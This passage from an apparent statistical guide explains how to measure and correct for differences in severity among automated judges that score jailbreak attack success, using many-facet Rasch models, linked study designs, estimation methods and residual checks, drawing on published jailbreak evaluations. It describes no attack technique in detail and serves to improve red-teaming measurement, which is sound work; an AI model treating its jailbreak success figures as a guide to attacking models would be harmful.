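Zhang's second experiment added two more judge models but gave each model different prompts. Sonnet received the first two wordings of the claim-by-claim prompts, MiniMax M2 received the first two wordings of the overall-assessment prompts, and GLM-5 received every prompt with the third wording. GLM-5 returned "harmful" 14.2% of the time, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax. These rates don't show that GLM-5 is the most lenient judge, because the third wording also raised the rates when Sonnet was the only judge. Sonnet's published rates for the prompts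 GLM-5 used average 17.0% over the six target models. If both experiments rated the same responses, GLM-5 is slightly more severe than Sonnet on the same prompts.

The second experiment alone could not reveal this, because any difference between the models might equally be due to their prompts. An analyst can estimate the effects of models and prompts separately by splitting the judge's severity into a term for each, but has to run at least some of the prompts on several models.

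Rewording a rubric can also change a judge's severity deliberately. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave four judges a strict and a lenient version of the same safety policy. The strict version forbids "any" violation and requires a verdict of "unsafe" when the judge is in doubt. The lenient version covers the same six kinds of behaviour but counts only clear and significant violations. The judges rated records of what AI agents had done, not jailbreak responses. Moving from the strict to the lenient policy flipped 32% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 70.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, with the other two judges in between. Of the 398 flips, 397 went from unsafe to safe, so the lenient policy made the judges more severe in the Rasch sense, where a more severe judge gives fewer "unsafe" verdicts.

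Weng and colleagues also tested rewrites of the policy that should not have changed any verdicts, since three annotators had certified that each one kept the policy's meaning. Some verdicts change even when a judge sees the identical prompt again, so the researchers first measured this baseline at temperature zero, the setting meant to minimise randomness. Between 0.7% and 6.8% of pairs of repeated verdicts disagreed. The rewrites flipped a further 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front flipped 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond the baseline. A larger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra flips from the rewrites, though the lenient policy still changed 59% of its verdicts.

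Adding irrelevant notes about versions and reviews to the judge prompt flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly to "unsafe". A team should therefore record the prompt's version outside the prompt itself.

### Two papers with no verdicts in common

Suppose one paper reports that attack A succeeds 60% of the time under judge 1, and another reports that attack B succeeds 40% of the time under judge 2. Both papers used the same requests and the same target model. With the request and target-model terms set to zero, the two results give

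$$A - C_1 = 0.405, \qquad B - C_2 = -0.405$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$A - B = 0.811 + (C_1 - C_2)$$

The data do not restrict the difference between the judges' severities, so any difference between the attacks fits them equally well. Anyone who compares the published rates directly is assuming that the judges are equally severe, as *Judging Plans and Facets* notes about raw scores in general.

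If the first team stored its responses, judge 2 can rate 100 of them. Say it accepts 35%, which is −0.619 logits. Judge 2 is then 0.405 + 0.619 = 1.02 logits more severe than judge 1, and attack B leads attack A by −0.405 + 0.619 = 0.21 logits. The published rates had put A ahead by 0.81. If B's rate also comes from 100 responses, the standard error of the new difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100\cdot 0.35\cdot 0.65}+\frac{1}{100\cdot 0.40\cdot 0.60}} \approx 0.29$$

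so the data are compatible with a lead for either attack.

Judge 1 plays no part in the final comparison. The 0.21 is the difference in logits between A's 35% and B's 40% under judge 2, which can be computed without a Rasch model. The model becomes useful when several partial links connect the attacks. Suppose judges 1 and 2 rate attack A, judges 2 and 3 rate attack B, and judges 1 and 3 rate attack C. An analyst can compare A and B directly under judge 2, or indirectly through C, which shares judge 1 with A and judge 3 with B. The model combines both comparisons. If they disagree by more than chance would explain, the judges probably differ in more than severity.

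When each of the six rates is near 40% and based on 100 separate responses, adding the second route cuts the standard error from 0.29 to 0.24. The gain is smaller when two judges rate the same responses, because an unusual sample then affects both of their rates. Long chains also give less precise estimates. If A and B were connected only through a chain of three such comparisons, the standard error would be 0.50.

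### What makes a design connected

A design is connected when shared responses link every judge to every other, directly or through other judges. A shared benchmark does not connect judges by itself. In an example from Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, raters 1 and 2 mark examinees 1 to 3, and raters 3 and 4 mark examinees 4 to 7. All four raters use the same five items, but the software still warns of two disjoint subsets. Two jailbreak papers that both use AdvBench also form two disjoint subsets if each has its own attacks and its own judge.

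The other facets need links too. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* describes a design in which the judges are properly linked, but one group of people performs only task X and another performs only task Y. If the second group scores higher, the data can't show whether its members are more able or task Y is easier. The same problem arises in a jailbreak study that tests one attack on AdvBench requests and another on HarmBench requests, and adding judges would not fix it. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) gives the usual rule for exams with three facets, that two tests must overlap in at least two of them. Two jailbreak studies with different attacks would therefore need to overlap in requests and target models as well as in judges.

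If nobody can collect more data, the analyst has to add an assumption, such as that the two sets of requests have the same average difficulty. This is reasonable if the study assigned requests to attacks at random, but it would be hard to defend for AdvBench and HarmBench, which different teams wrote for different purposes. Winsteps suggests trying more than one such assumption and comparing the results.

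Even when judges are linked, the data may not give a finite estimate of the gap in their severity. In a response-level model with two judges, the estimated gap is the logarithm of the number of responses that only the lenient judge accepts divided by the number that only the severe judge accepts. Suppose that in the example above both judges accept 30 of the 100 responses to attack A, judge 1 alone accepts another 30, and judge 2 alone accepts 5. The gap is ln(30/5) = 1.79 logits, which is larger than the 1.02 from the overall rates because averaging over unlike responses shrinks the gap. If judge 2 had instead accepted 35 of judge 1's 60 successes and nothing else, judge 2 alone would have accepted none, and the gap would have no finite estimate.

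Some of the judges in the policy experiment behaved almost exactly this way. DeepSeek flipped 141 verdicts in one direction and none in the other when it moved to the lenient policy. For GPT-5.4-mini the counts were 122 and 1, so the resulting gap of 4.8 logits depends entirely on one verdict. A third judge that disagrees in both directions with each of the other two would supply the missing information.

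Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, calls this kind of gap a Guttman split. Such a split can be hard to notice. Linacre took ten years to find one in a set of Olympic skating scores, where every judge rated each of the top five performances at least as high as any of the other 75. Those scores show that the five were better but not by how much.

### Who rates what

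The smallest connected design can need far fewer ratings than a complete one. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* compares three plans for 32 examinees who each write three essays, with 12 judges. Having every judge rate every essay takes 1,152 ratings. A plan with partial overlap takes 180, and a minimal plan in which each essay gets one rating takes 96. All three put the examinees, essays and judges on one scale, but the estimates become less precise as the number of ratings falls.

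The minimal plan works because the same examinees and essay topics recur across judges. A jailbreak study could link its judges through shared attacks and requests in the same way, but this would be a poor choice because each response would get only one verdict. A response-level model could not then separate the judge's effect from the response's, and nobody could check whether two judges accept the same responses.

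More useful options appear below for a study the size of Wan and colleagues', with 2,080 responses and eight judges. The anchor set of 200 is only an illustration, since the size needed depends on the precision required.

| Design | Verdicts | What the analyst can test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed: every judge rates every response | 16,640 | Severity, and agreement and judge-by-attack interactions for every pair of judges |
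| Linked blocks: two judges rate each response, and the pairs form a ring | 4,160 | Severity, but agreement on individual responses only for judges that share a block |
| Common anchor responses: all judges rate 200 responses, and one judge rates each of the others | 3,480 | Severity, but agreement on individual responses only within the 200 |

In the ring, each judge shares 260 responses with each of two neighbours. The analyst could instead rotate through all 28 possible pairs, which would share about 74 responses each. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, compared similar options for exams with two raters per examinee. Standard errors were slightly smaller when raters shared many examinees with two colleagues than when they shared one examinee with each of many colleagues. Rotating through all pairs therefore loses little precision, and it gives the analyst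 some direct evidence on every pair of judges.

DeMars and colleagues also considered exams in which most examinees receive only one rating. The best way to link the raters in these exams was to have them all rate one common set of examinees, although the standard errors were still larger than when every examinee received two ratings. Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call such a set a linkage set in *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation*.

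For jailbreaks, the common set should cover every attack, request category and target model in the study. If most attacks fail, a random sample would be mostly wasted on responses that every judge rejects. The set should instead oversample responses on which a few trial judges disagree, and include a random part so that it doesn't consist only of odd cases. Verdicts on the oversampled part can be used to compare judges but not to compute an ASR.

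A fully crossed design is usually the right default for automated judges, because each extra verdict takes only one model call. Exams use sparse designs mainly because examiners' time is expensive. Human labels for jailbreaks are expensive too, so people can rate a common subset while the automated judges rate everything, roughly as Wan and colleagues did.

With a sparse design, correcting for judge severity can make a comparison of attacks worse. If two judges really differ by 0.2 logits and that difference is estimated with a standard error of 0.3, the correction will typically add more error than it removes.

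### Storing responses and repeating calls

Researchers can link two studies later only if someone kept the responses. Running the attack again may not reproduce them, because the target model may respond differently or no longer be available. Each record needs the plain request, the attacked request, the full response, the exact target model and its settings, and the attempt number. The HarmBench classifier needs a description of the behaviour, which the plain request provides but an encoded one might not. The files will contain harmful material, so a team may have to share them under restricted access.

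The judge's side of the record should be equally complete. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 Portuguese essays three times each, and stored every request and reply verbatim. Partway through, the provider cut off access to one judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which had finished the Portuguese essays but never graded the English ones. The loss could have broken the design if the study had collected its verdicts one judge at a time over several months. Running all judges on the same batch of responses within a short period reduces this risk and leaves less time for a provider to change a model.

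Repeated calls show how consistent a judge is, but they do not correct its biases. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, differences in overall severity made up 16.7% of the variance in scores. Another 14.3% came from judges consistently disagreeing about particular essays, and 7.8% came from a judge's variation between calls. Correcting for severity leaves the last two parts. Averaging three calls to one judge would reduce their total by 23%, while averaging one call to each of three judges would reduce it by 67%. It is therefore usually better to add judges than to call the same judge again.

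Some repeat calls are still useful because, without them, an analyst can't tell whether two judges consistently disagree about a response or one of them would have answered differently on another call. Repeating a few hundred calls, spread over all attacks and judges, is enough for an initial check. The repeats should not enter the model as independent verdicts.

Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7. At temperature zero, the variation between calls fell by 38% to 100%, depending on the judge, and average severity hardly changed. Temperature zero is a sensible setting for the main run, but the results from Weng and colleagues show that it doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. A rule that takes the majority of three calls, or the highest of three scores, defines another judge, and the highest of three will be more lenient than a single call.

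### Refusals by the judge and unreadable verdicts

A language model judge may refuse to read harmful text or return output that the study's software can't interpret. The missing verdicts are unlikely to be random, because a judge is probably most likely to refuse when the response is plainly dangerous, which is also when the attack is most likely to have succeeded.

Suppose a judge accepts 30 of 100 responses, rejects 60 and refuses to rate 10. Dropping the refusals gives an ASR of 33%, counting them as failures gives 30%, and counting them as successes gives 40%. The gap between 30% and 40% is 0.44 logits, which is as large as many real differences between judges. Software that only searches the output for "yes" will count the refusals as failures without anyone noticing. The dataset needs separate codes for a refusal by the judge, an unreadable verdict and a call that never ran.

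Mu tried to avoid refusals by running the prompted judges on an uncensored version of a Qwen model. This is practical, but it changes the judge, so a severity estimated for the JailbreakBench prompt on that model does not carry over to the same prompt on another model. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* dropped Llama Guard 3 because its output was unusable.

Unreadable verdicts can change a study's conclusions. In Weng and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Flash often returned malformed output, even after two retries. Among readable verdicts, equivalent rewrites flipped 7.6% beyond the baseline. Counting every unreadable pair as a flip raised the figure to 26.6%. The team had avoided the providers' structured output settings because support was uneven. Gemini 3 Flash accepted the setting but still returned ordinary prose.

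Zhang excluded the 4.6% of verdicts that were unreadable and checked whether this mattered. Counting them all as safe barely changed the effect of the prompts, while counting them all as harmful increased the average swing from 11.5 to 13.7 points. However, the 11.5-point figure does not match the main experiment, where the average swing was 13.4 points with the same verdicts excluded. The check's figures are much closer to those of the experiment with three judge models, so it may have used the wrong data. It is therefore still unclear how much the unreadable verdicts affect the main result.

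A judge should be retried only when its output is unreadable, because retrying until it returns a particular verdict would bias the results. If more than a few verdicts are still missing after the retries, the analyst should fit the model twice, once counting the missing verdicts as attack successes and once as failures, and report both fits.

### Checklist and warning signs

Before collecting the main set of verdicts:

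- Give every combination of model version, prompt and cutoff its own judge label. Record the temperature, output format, parsing rule, retry rule and date with it.
- Test every attack on the same requests and target models, with the same number of attempts.
- Have every automated judge rate every response if the budget allows. Otherwise, choose a common set that includes every attack.
- If the study compares both models and prompts as judges, run several prompts on several models.
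- Fix the cutoffs in advance, and store the original scores and the judge's full output.
- Decide how to code refusals and unreadable verdicts, and which calls to repeat.
- Invent verdicts that follow the planned design and fit the model to them. Winsteps recommends this for finding missing links while they are still cheap to add.
- Fit the model again after the first real batch, before collecting the rest.

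The software Facets checks for disconnected subsets automatically. In other software, an analyst can build a table with one row per verdict and one column for each attack, request, target model and judge, with a 1 where the verdict involves that element and a 0 elsewhere. For a connected four-facet design, the rank of this table (the number of linearly independent columns) is three less than the number of columns. A lower rank means a link is missing. This rank check doesn't detect Guttman splits, because it doesn't use the verdicts themselves.

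A warning about disjoint subsets is the clearest sign of a broken design. JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, published a question from someone who saw this warning after a speech contest. The 51 students spoke in three rooms, each with its own panel of three judges, and the three highest scorers won prizes. Nobody could tell whether the winners were better speakers or had more lenient panels. Three laboratories that each test their own attacks with their own judges would get the same warning.

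Other signs are easier to miss. If centring a different facet changes the difference between two attacks, the data don't determine that difference. Very slow estimation can be a sign of a Guttman split, and so can a wide empty stretch on the scale between two groups of attacks or judges. The skating scores had such a split, and estimation took more than 700 passes through the data, where about 20 are normal. Good standard errors and fit statistics don't rule out a missing link between subsets because, according to Winsteps, it affects neither.

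## Estimating judge severity and its uncertainty

In a response-level Rasch model, every response has its own value θ, which measures how far the response goes toward success. A study with 1,040 responses and eight judges therefore has 1,040 values of θ but only seven independent differences in severity. Estimation methods differ mainly in how they handle θ. The choice of method can change the estimated severities a good deal, especially with only two or three judges.

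### Conditional and joint estimation

Conditional estimation removes θ from the calculation. Take two judges with severities *C*₁ and *C*₂. For any one response, the probability that only judge 1 accepts it, divided by the probability that only judge 2 accepts it, is

$$\frac{P(\text{only judge 1})}{P(\text{only judge 2})} = \frac{e^{\theta-C_1}}{e^{\theta-C_2}} = e^{C_2-C_1}$$

θ cancels, so the ratio is the same for a borderline response as for a blatant one. If judge 1 alone accepts *b* responses and judge 2 alone accepts *c*, the estimate and its approximate standard error are

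$$C_2 - C_1 = \ln\frac{b}{c}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}}$$

Neither formula uses the responses on which the judges agree. Two judges can both reject a clearly failed jailbreak however much they differ in severity, so their agreement carries no information about that difference.

With more judges, the method models which judges accepted a response, given how many did. If three of eight judges accepted it, there are 56 possible trios, and the model gives the probability of the actual trio without using θ. The severity estimates are the values that make the observed combinations most probable. A response that all eight judges accepted or rejected allows only one combination, so it doesn't affect the estimates.

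Joint estimation treats every θ as another parameter to estimate. According to Winsteps' *Estimation considerations*, the program Facets gives all the parameters starting values, updates each one as though the others were known, and repeats this until the values stop changing. The expected total for every response and every judge then equals the observed total.

With two judges, joint estimation doubles the gap between their severities. If exactly one judge accepts a response, joint estimation puts that response's θ midway between the two severities, so the modeled log-odds that judge 1 accepts it are half the gap. In the data, the log-odds that judge 1 was the one who accepted such a response are ln(*b*/*c*), where *b* is the number of responses only judge 1 accepted and *c* is the number only judge 2 accepted. Setting half the gap equal to ln(*b*/*c*) gives an estimated gap of 2 ln(*b*/*c*).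 Collecting more responses doesn't help, because each one adds another θ to estimate.

The bias shrinks as the number of judges grows. A common correction multiplies the estimates by (*J*−1)/*J* for *J* judges, which implies that joint estimation widens the gaps between estimates by about 14% with eight judges. Facets does not correct for the bias. According to Winsteps, the bias is a minor concern in most many-facet analyses, partly because the datasets are large. That seems reasonable for an attack-level model, where each attack has hundreds of verdicts, but not for a response-level model with two judges.

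An analyst can use simulation to estimate the bias in a particular design. The analyst generates at least ten datasets from the fitted values, refits the model to each, and plots the average new estimates against the original ones. If the slope is 1.14, dividing the original estimates by 1.14 removes most of the bias.

### Marginal and Bayesian estimation

Marginal estimation assumes that the θ values follow a distribution, usually a bell curve, and estimates its spread along with the severities. For each response, the software calculates the probability of the observed verdicts at a grid of θ values, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to θ values that are more likely under the assumed distribution. The R package mfrmr uses 31 grid points by default. Unanimous responses do affect the estimates here, because they help to locate the curve. The centre of the curve can also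 depend on the attack, the request and the target model, so the same fit can estimate attack strengths.

The assumed bell curve is the weak point. In the GCG experiment by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges unanimously rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and unanimously accepted 10. A large group of refusals with a few successes doesn't look much like a bell curve, and the mismatch can distort the severity estimates. Conditional estimation doesn't assume a curve, so comparing its estimates with these is a useful check.

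Sunkavalli estimated the essay judges' severities by both marginal and joint estimation. The order of the judges was the same, but the joint estimates were further apart in logits. Severities from papers that used different methods are therefore not directly comparable, even if the judges and responses were the same.

According to Winsteps, conditional and marginal methods force many facets into two, "items" and "persons", and the estimates change with the facet chosen as the items. This is less of a worry for jailbreak judges, because the judges naturally serve as the items and the responses as the persons.

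Bayesian estimation gives every unknown a prior distribution, then draws many sets of values that are plausible given the verdicts. Patz and colleagues gave each rater's severity a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, which is wide enough to have little influence when the data are informative. They discarded the first 1,000 draws, kept the next 10,000, and reported medians and 95% intervals. For 38 raters and 11 test items, this took about half an hour on a desktop computer of the time. The draws can also be used to estimate other quantities, such as the probability that one attack is stronger than another. When there are few disagreements, however, the prior can largely determine the estimates.

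### Software

Facets remains the specialised program for joint estimation and, according to Winsteps, runs on Windows. For R users, the *mfrmr* package (Komuro, 2026) offers joint, marginal and conditional estimation, and its guide advises starting with the marginal method. Sunkavalli used another R package, TAM, for the marginal fit, and *rm.facets* in sirt is a further option.

General statistical software can also do the job. As *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* demonstrates, the many-facet Rasch model is a kind of mixed model, with a random term for the examinee's ability and fixed terms for items and judges. In the R package lme4, a response-level model for success/failure verdicts has the formula

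`success ~ attack + target + judge + (1 | request) + (1 | response)`

The last two terms allow for bell-shaped variation among requests and among responses. Every response needs its own identifier, which all its verdicts share. The judge coefficients measure leniency, so reversing their signs gives severities.

Writing a custom program is also practical. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted 17 judges in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, using joint maximum likelihood with a small penalty on large values to keep every estimate finite. The program also forced the rating scale's thresholds into ascending order, which means disordered thresholds can't appear as a warning sign.

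### Eight judges against one human

The counts that Wan and colleagues published are enough to estimate each automated judge's severity relative to their human annotator. Refusal matching counted as successes 27 GCG responses that the human had rejected, and missed 7 that the human had accepted. Refusal matching is therefore ln(27/7) = 1.35 logits more lenient than the human, with a standard error of √(1/27 + 1/7) = 0.42. Joint estimation would have given 2.70 logits. The table applies the conditional formula to all eight judges, and negative numbers mean a judge is more lenient than the human.

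| Judge | Added | Missed | Severity relative to human | Standard error | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 27 | 7 | −1.35 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | −1.90 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 21 | +1.25 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | −0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 16 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no criteria | 12 | 10 | −0.18 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
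| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 24 | 7 | −1.23 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, with criteria | 8 | 9 | +0.12 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI Moderation nearly matches the human in severity and has the smallest standard error, yet it agrees with the human least. Its 80 disagreements are split almost evenly between additions and misses, so they nearly cancel in the severity estimate while making it more precise. The standard error measures only how precisely the data determine the ratio of additions to misses, so a poor judge can have a small one.

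The toxicity classifier that Wan and colleagues dropped is an even clearer example. It added 3 successes and missed all 48 that the human found. The formula gives it a severity 2.77 logits above the human's, with a standard error of 0.60. An analyst who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the classifier was a strict but usable judge.

The gaps in severity are much larger than the overall acceptance rates suggest, because the many plain failures bring those rates closer together. Refusal matching accepted 6.5% of the responses and the human accepted 4.6%, a difference of only 0.37 logits.

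The estimates for the other judges depend on few disagreements. For Llama Guard 3, an exact 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 3.6 logits more lenient, which is wider and more lopsided than the standard error implies. The estimates also depend on a single annotator. If she had rejected two of the three responses that Llama Guard 3 missed, its estimate would have been 3.00 logits more lenient instead of 1.90. Wan and colleagues released their evaluation data, so other researchers could fit all eight judges together without collecting new verdicts.

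### How many responses to collect

The same formula gives the required sample size. If *n* disagreements split evenly, the standard error is 2/√*n*, so 100 disagreements give 0.2. Refusal matching and the human disagreed on 34 of 1,040 responses, or 3.3%. At that rate, getting 100 disagreements would take about 3,000 responses. An uneven split requires more responses. With refusal matching's ratio of 27 to 7, 100 disagreements would give a standard error of 0.25, and reaching 0.2 would take about 4,700 responses.

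Detecting a half-logit difference in severity between two judges with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 130 disagreements, or 4,000 responses at the same disagreement rate. The guideline of 30 ratings per judge, which comes from exam work, is far too low here because 30 responses would produce about one disagreement.

Since most of those responses would be refusals, a team may want to keep mainly the ones on which the judges disagree. This is safe for conditional estimates of the severity differences among those judges, provided that the selection depends on how many judges accepted a response and not on which ones. Leaving out unanimous responses changes neither *b* nor *c*, but it would distort the ASR. The human accepted 35% of the 112 responses that divided the eight judges but only 4.6% of the full set. Estimating the ASR requires a random sample, or weights that restore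 each kind of response to its true share.

If people later label only the responses on which the automated judges disagreed, the sample excludes any success that all those judges missed, so the people look more severe than they are. Labelling a random sample of the unanimous responses as well, and weighting it accordingly, removes this bias.

Selecting responses by one judge's verdict is worse. If a team built a balanced set from the 48 responses that the human accepted and a random 48 of the 992 that the human rejected, refusal matching would still miss 7 of the accepted responses but would add only about 1.3 of the rejected ones on average. It would appear 1.68 logits more severe than the human instead of 1.35 more lenient. If people labelled only the responses that refusal matching had accepted, they would find its additions but none of its misses, and its severity would have no finite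 estimate. Patz and colleagues mention a related problem in exams, where an expert's decision to give a second rating can be informative about the first.

A stronger attack could cause the same reversal without any selection. Refusal matching missed 15% of the responses that the human labeled successes, and it counted 3% of the human's failures as successes. If it kept those error rates on an attack that succeeded half the time, it would miss five successes for every failure it counted as a success. A Rasch model assumes that this ratio is the same for every attack, so a severity estimated on a weak attack may not hold for a strong one.

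### Several verdicts on one response

An attack-level model counts eight verdicts on one response as eight independent observations, although they are usually correlated. If any two verdicts on a response have a correlation of ρ, then *m* judges are worth

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent verdicts. With eight judges and ρ = 0.6, each response is worth 1.54 verdicts, so 100 responses supply about 154 and not 800. A standard error that assumed 800 would be too small by a factor of 2.3. Adding more judges could never raise the total above 100/0.6, or about 167. The 0.6 is an illustration, but it lies within the range of the kappas in the table, which are close to correlations when two judges accept similar numbers of responses.

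In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) apply this formula to the errors of ten judges asked to choose the better of two responses. Each judge combined one of five language models with one of two prompting styles. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

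Such losses can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues resampled panels of 100 response pairs and tested whether the judges favoured the better responses. They found a significant difference in 79% of the panels when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when it used one observation per pair. For an attack, the equivalent is to average the eight verdicts on each response and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

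Ignoring the dependence between ratings of the same response makes attack strengths look too certain and differences in judges' overall rates look too uncertain. For example, the overall rates of refusal matching and the human differ by 0.37 logits. If they had rated different responses, this difference would have a standard error of 0.19 and fall just short of significance. Because they rated the same responses and mostly agreed, the correct standard error is 0.11.

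A cluster bootstrap handles both cases. Sunkavalli drew 1,000 new samples of essays, keeping all the ratings of an essay together, and refitted the model to each sample. The most severe judge was estimated at 2.34 logits, with a 99% interval from 2.03 to 2.37. A single standard error would not have shown this asymmetry. For jailbreaks, resampling whole requests is safer than resampling responses because the same request usually appears under several attacks and target models.

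The dependence can also go into the model, through the term *e*ₙ for the variation that attack, request and target model leave unexplained. If *e*ₙ has a standard deviation of σ logits, two judges' underlying reactions to the same response have a correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3}$$

where π²/3, about 3.29, is the variance of the random part of a single verdict. A σ of 2.2 gives a correlation of 0.6, although the correlation between the yes/no verdicts themselves is lower. More judges determine each *e*ₙ more precisely, but the variation between responses remains. The standard error of an attack's strength therefore can't fall below a floor set by the number of responses and requests.

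### The hierarchical rater model

The hierarchical rater model of Patz and colleagues, which gives each response an unobserved "ideal rating", describes each judge with two numbers. If the ideal rating is ξ, the probability that judge *j* returns category *k* is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(k-\xi-\varphi_j)^2}{2\psi_j^2}\right)$$

Here φ is the judge's bias in scale points and ψ is the judge's inconsistency. The sign is the reverse of the Rasch convention, so a severe judge has a negative φ. On a scale from 0 to 2, a judge with φ = −0.6 and ψ = 0.5 would give a 2 to only 39% of the responses that deserve one. It would give 59% of them a 1 and 2% of them a 0.

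The second number, ψ, is the more useful one here. It would be large for OpenAI Moderation, whose severity estimate doesn't reflect its many disagreements with the human.

Patz and colleagues tested the hierarchical model on simulated data with 500 examinees, five items and three raters per answer. The true variance of the examinees' ability was 4. The hierarchical model estimated 4.25, with an interval from 3.12 to 5.40. The standard many-facet model estimated 3.32, and its narrower interval, from 2.82 to 3.89, excluded the true value. It also underestimated the range of item difficulties, at 3.5 logits instead of 4. The simulation favoured the hierarchical model because the researchers had used it to generate the data. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2022) also found the hierarchical model consistently more accurate when two raters scored each answer, but they compared it with an ordinary test model,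 not a many-facet one.

For success/failure verdicts, the model needs at least three judges unless trusted labels are available. Three judges can produce eight combinations of verdicts, which supply seven independent frequencies. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the share of true successes and each judge's true positive and false positive rates. It can then fit the data perfectly, so the data can't be used to test it. Eight judges supply 255 independent frequencies for 17 unknowns, which leaves plenty for testing. The calculation assumes that judges err independently once the ideal rating is known, which isn't true if several judges share errors.

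### Attacks at 0% or 100%

Joint and conditional estimation give no finite strength for an attack that never succeeds, because a lower value always fits slightly better. An attack that always succeeds has the same problem in the other direction. Programs often report a number anyway by moving the total slightly away from the extreme, but the size of that adjustment is arbitrary and changes the estimate. For an attack that fails on all 100 responses, counting half a success gives −5.3 logits and counting 0.3 of a success gives −5.8. A prior or an assumed distribution of attack strengths also produces a finite value, but that value depends heavily on the assumption.

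An upper limit is more informative. With no successes in 100 responses, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3%, or −3.5 logits. If eight judges all score the same 100 responses as failures, the limit stays near 3%. Treating their verdicts as 800 independent failures would lower it to 0.4%, even though the attack still produced only 100 responses. In plots, mfrmr marks such extreme cases with triangles at the end of the scale, which seems better than drawing them as ordinary points.

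A judge's severity can also lack a finite estimate. On the Llama-3 responses, the HarmBench classifier missed 16 attacks that the human labeled successful and added none that the human labeled failed, so the difference in severity between them has no finite estimate. An exact 95% interval puts the classifier at least 1.3 logits more severe. On the Llama-2 responses, it missed 5 and added 6, which makes it 0.18 logits more lenient than the human, with a standard error of 0.61. The pooled estimate, which makes the classifier 1.25 logits more severe, describes neither target model well. A judge that gives every response the same verdict has no finite severity estimate and contributes nothing to the comparison of attacks, so the analyst should remove it and report that it was constant.

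### Judges that repeat themselves

Refusal matching always returns the same verdict for the same text, so repeated runs add no information. Running it three times would turn 27 additions and 7 misses into 81 and 21. The estimate would stay at 1.35 logits, but its apparent standard error would fall from 0.42 to 0.24.

Language models can behave in the same way. One of Sunkavalli's judges gave identical scores on every call at temperature zero. The 17 judges in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* always chose the most probable next word, so changing the random seed would not have produced independent ratings. Even when a judge's repeated verdicts on a response differ, they share its tendency to score that response high or low. Sunkavalli therefore calculated the fit statistics from only the first of three calls.

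The mfrmr software warns about exact duplicates and suggests adding a facet for rating occasion. That facet can detect a judge that grows more lenient between the first call and the third, but it doesn't make the calls independent. The simplest solution is to enter only one verdict from each judge for each response.

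## Testing whether judges differ only in severity

A Rasch fit estimates a severity for every judge, even one that applies a different criterion from the others. Correcting an attack success rate (ASR) for severity helps only if severity accounts for most of the disagreement between judges. An analyst can test this without collecting more data, starting with the differences between each judge's verdicts and the model's predictions.

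### Residuals

For each verdict, the fitted model gives a probability *P* that the judge returns "success". The residual is *x* − *P*, where *x* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A judge that rejects a response it had a 90% chance of accepting therefore gets a residual of −0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation of the verdict gives the standardised residual:

$$z = \frac{x-P}{\sqrt{P(1-P)}}$$

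If the model holds, the standardised residuals have a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. But values close to these don't prove that the model holds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* reports standard deviations of 1.02 for eight human raters and 1.03 for 17 language models in the fits to ratings of news summaries, yet the two groups' residuals followed different patterns.

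Averaging each judge's residuals within each attack, target model and category of request is more informative. If judges differ only in severity, all these averages should be close to zero. It is also worth grouping the residuals by response length. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a HarmBench finding that ASR falls as target models write longer responses. Extra text at the end of a harmful answer can hardly make it harmless, so they suspect that judges' error rates change with length. They also cite evidence that language models favour their own output, which is a reason to compare responses from the judge's own developer with the rest.

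The residuals also give a rough size for any effect. Summing over one judge's verdicts on one attack, the judge's extra leniency in logits is about

$$\frac{\sum (x-P)}{\sum P(1-P)}$$

Suppose the model predicts that a judge will accept 100 of 400 responses to an attack, but the judge accepts 140. Suppose also that *P*(1−*P*) sums to 60 over the 400 responses, where *P* is the predicted probability that the judge accepts a response. The judge is about 40/60 = 0.67 logits more lenient on this attack than its overall severity predicts, with a standard error of about 1/√60 = 0.13. The values of *P* should come from a response-level model, because averaging over unlike responses can create a false interaction between judge and attack.

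### Infit and outfit

Infit and outfit each condense a judge's residuals into one number, called a mean-square. For a judge with *N* verdicts,

$$\text{outfit} = \frac{1}{N}\sum z^2, \qquad \text{infit} = \frac{\sum (x-P)^2}{\sum P(1-P)}$$

Infit and outfit should both be near 1. Infit depends mostly on responses where the judge could plausibly have given either verdict, while outfit reacts strongly to rare, unexpected verdicts.

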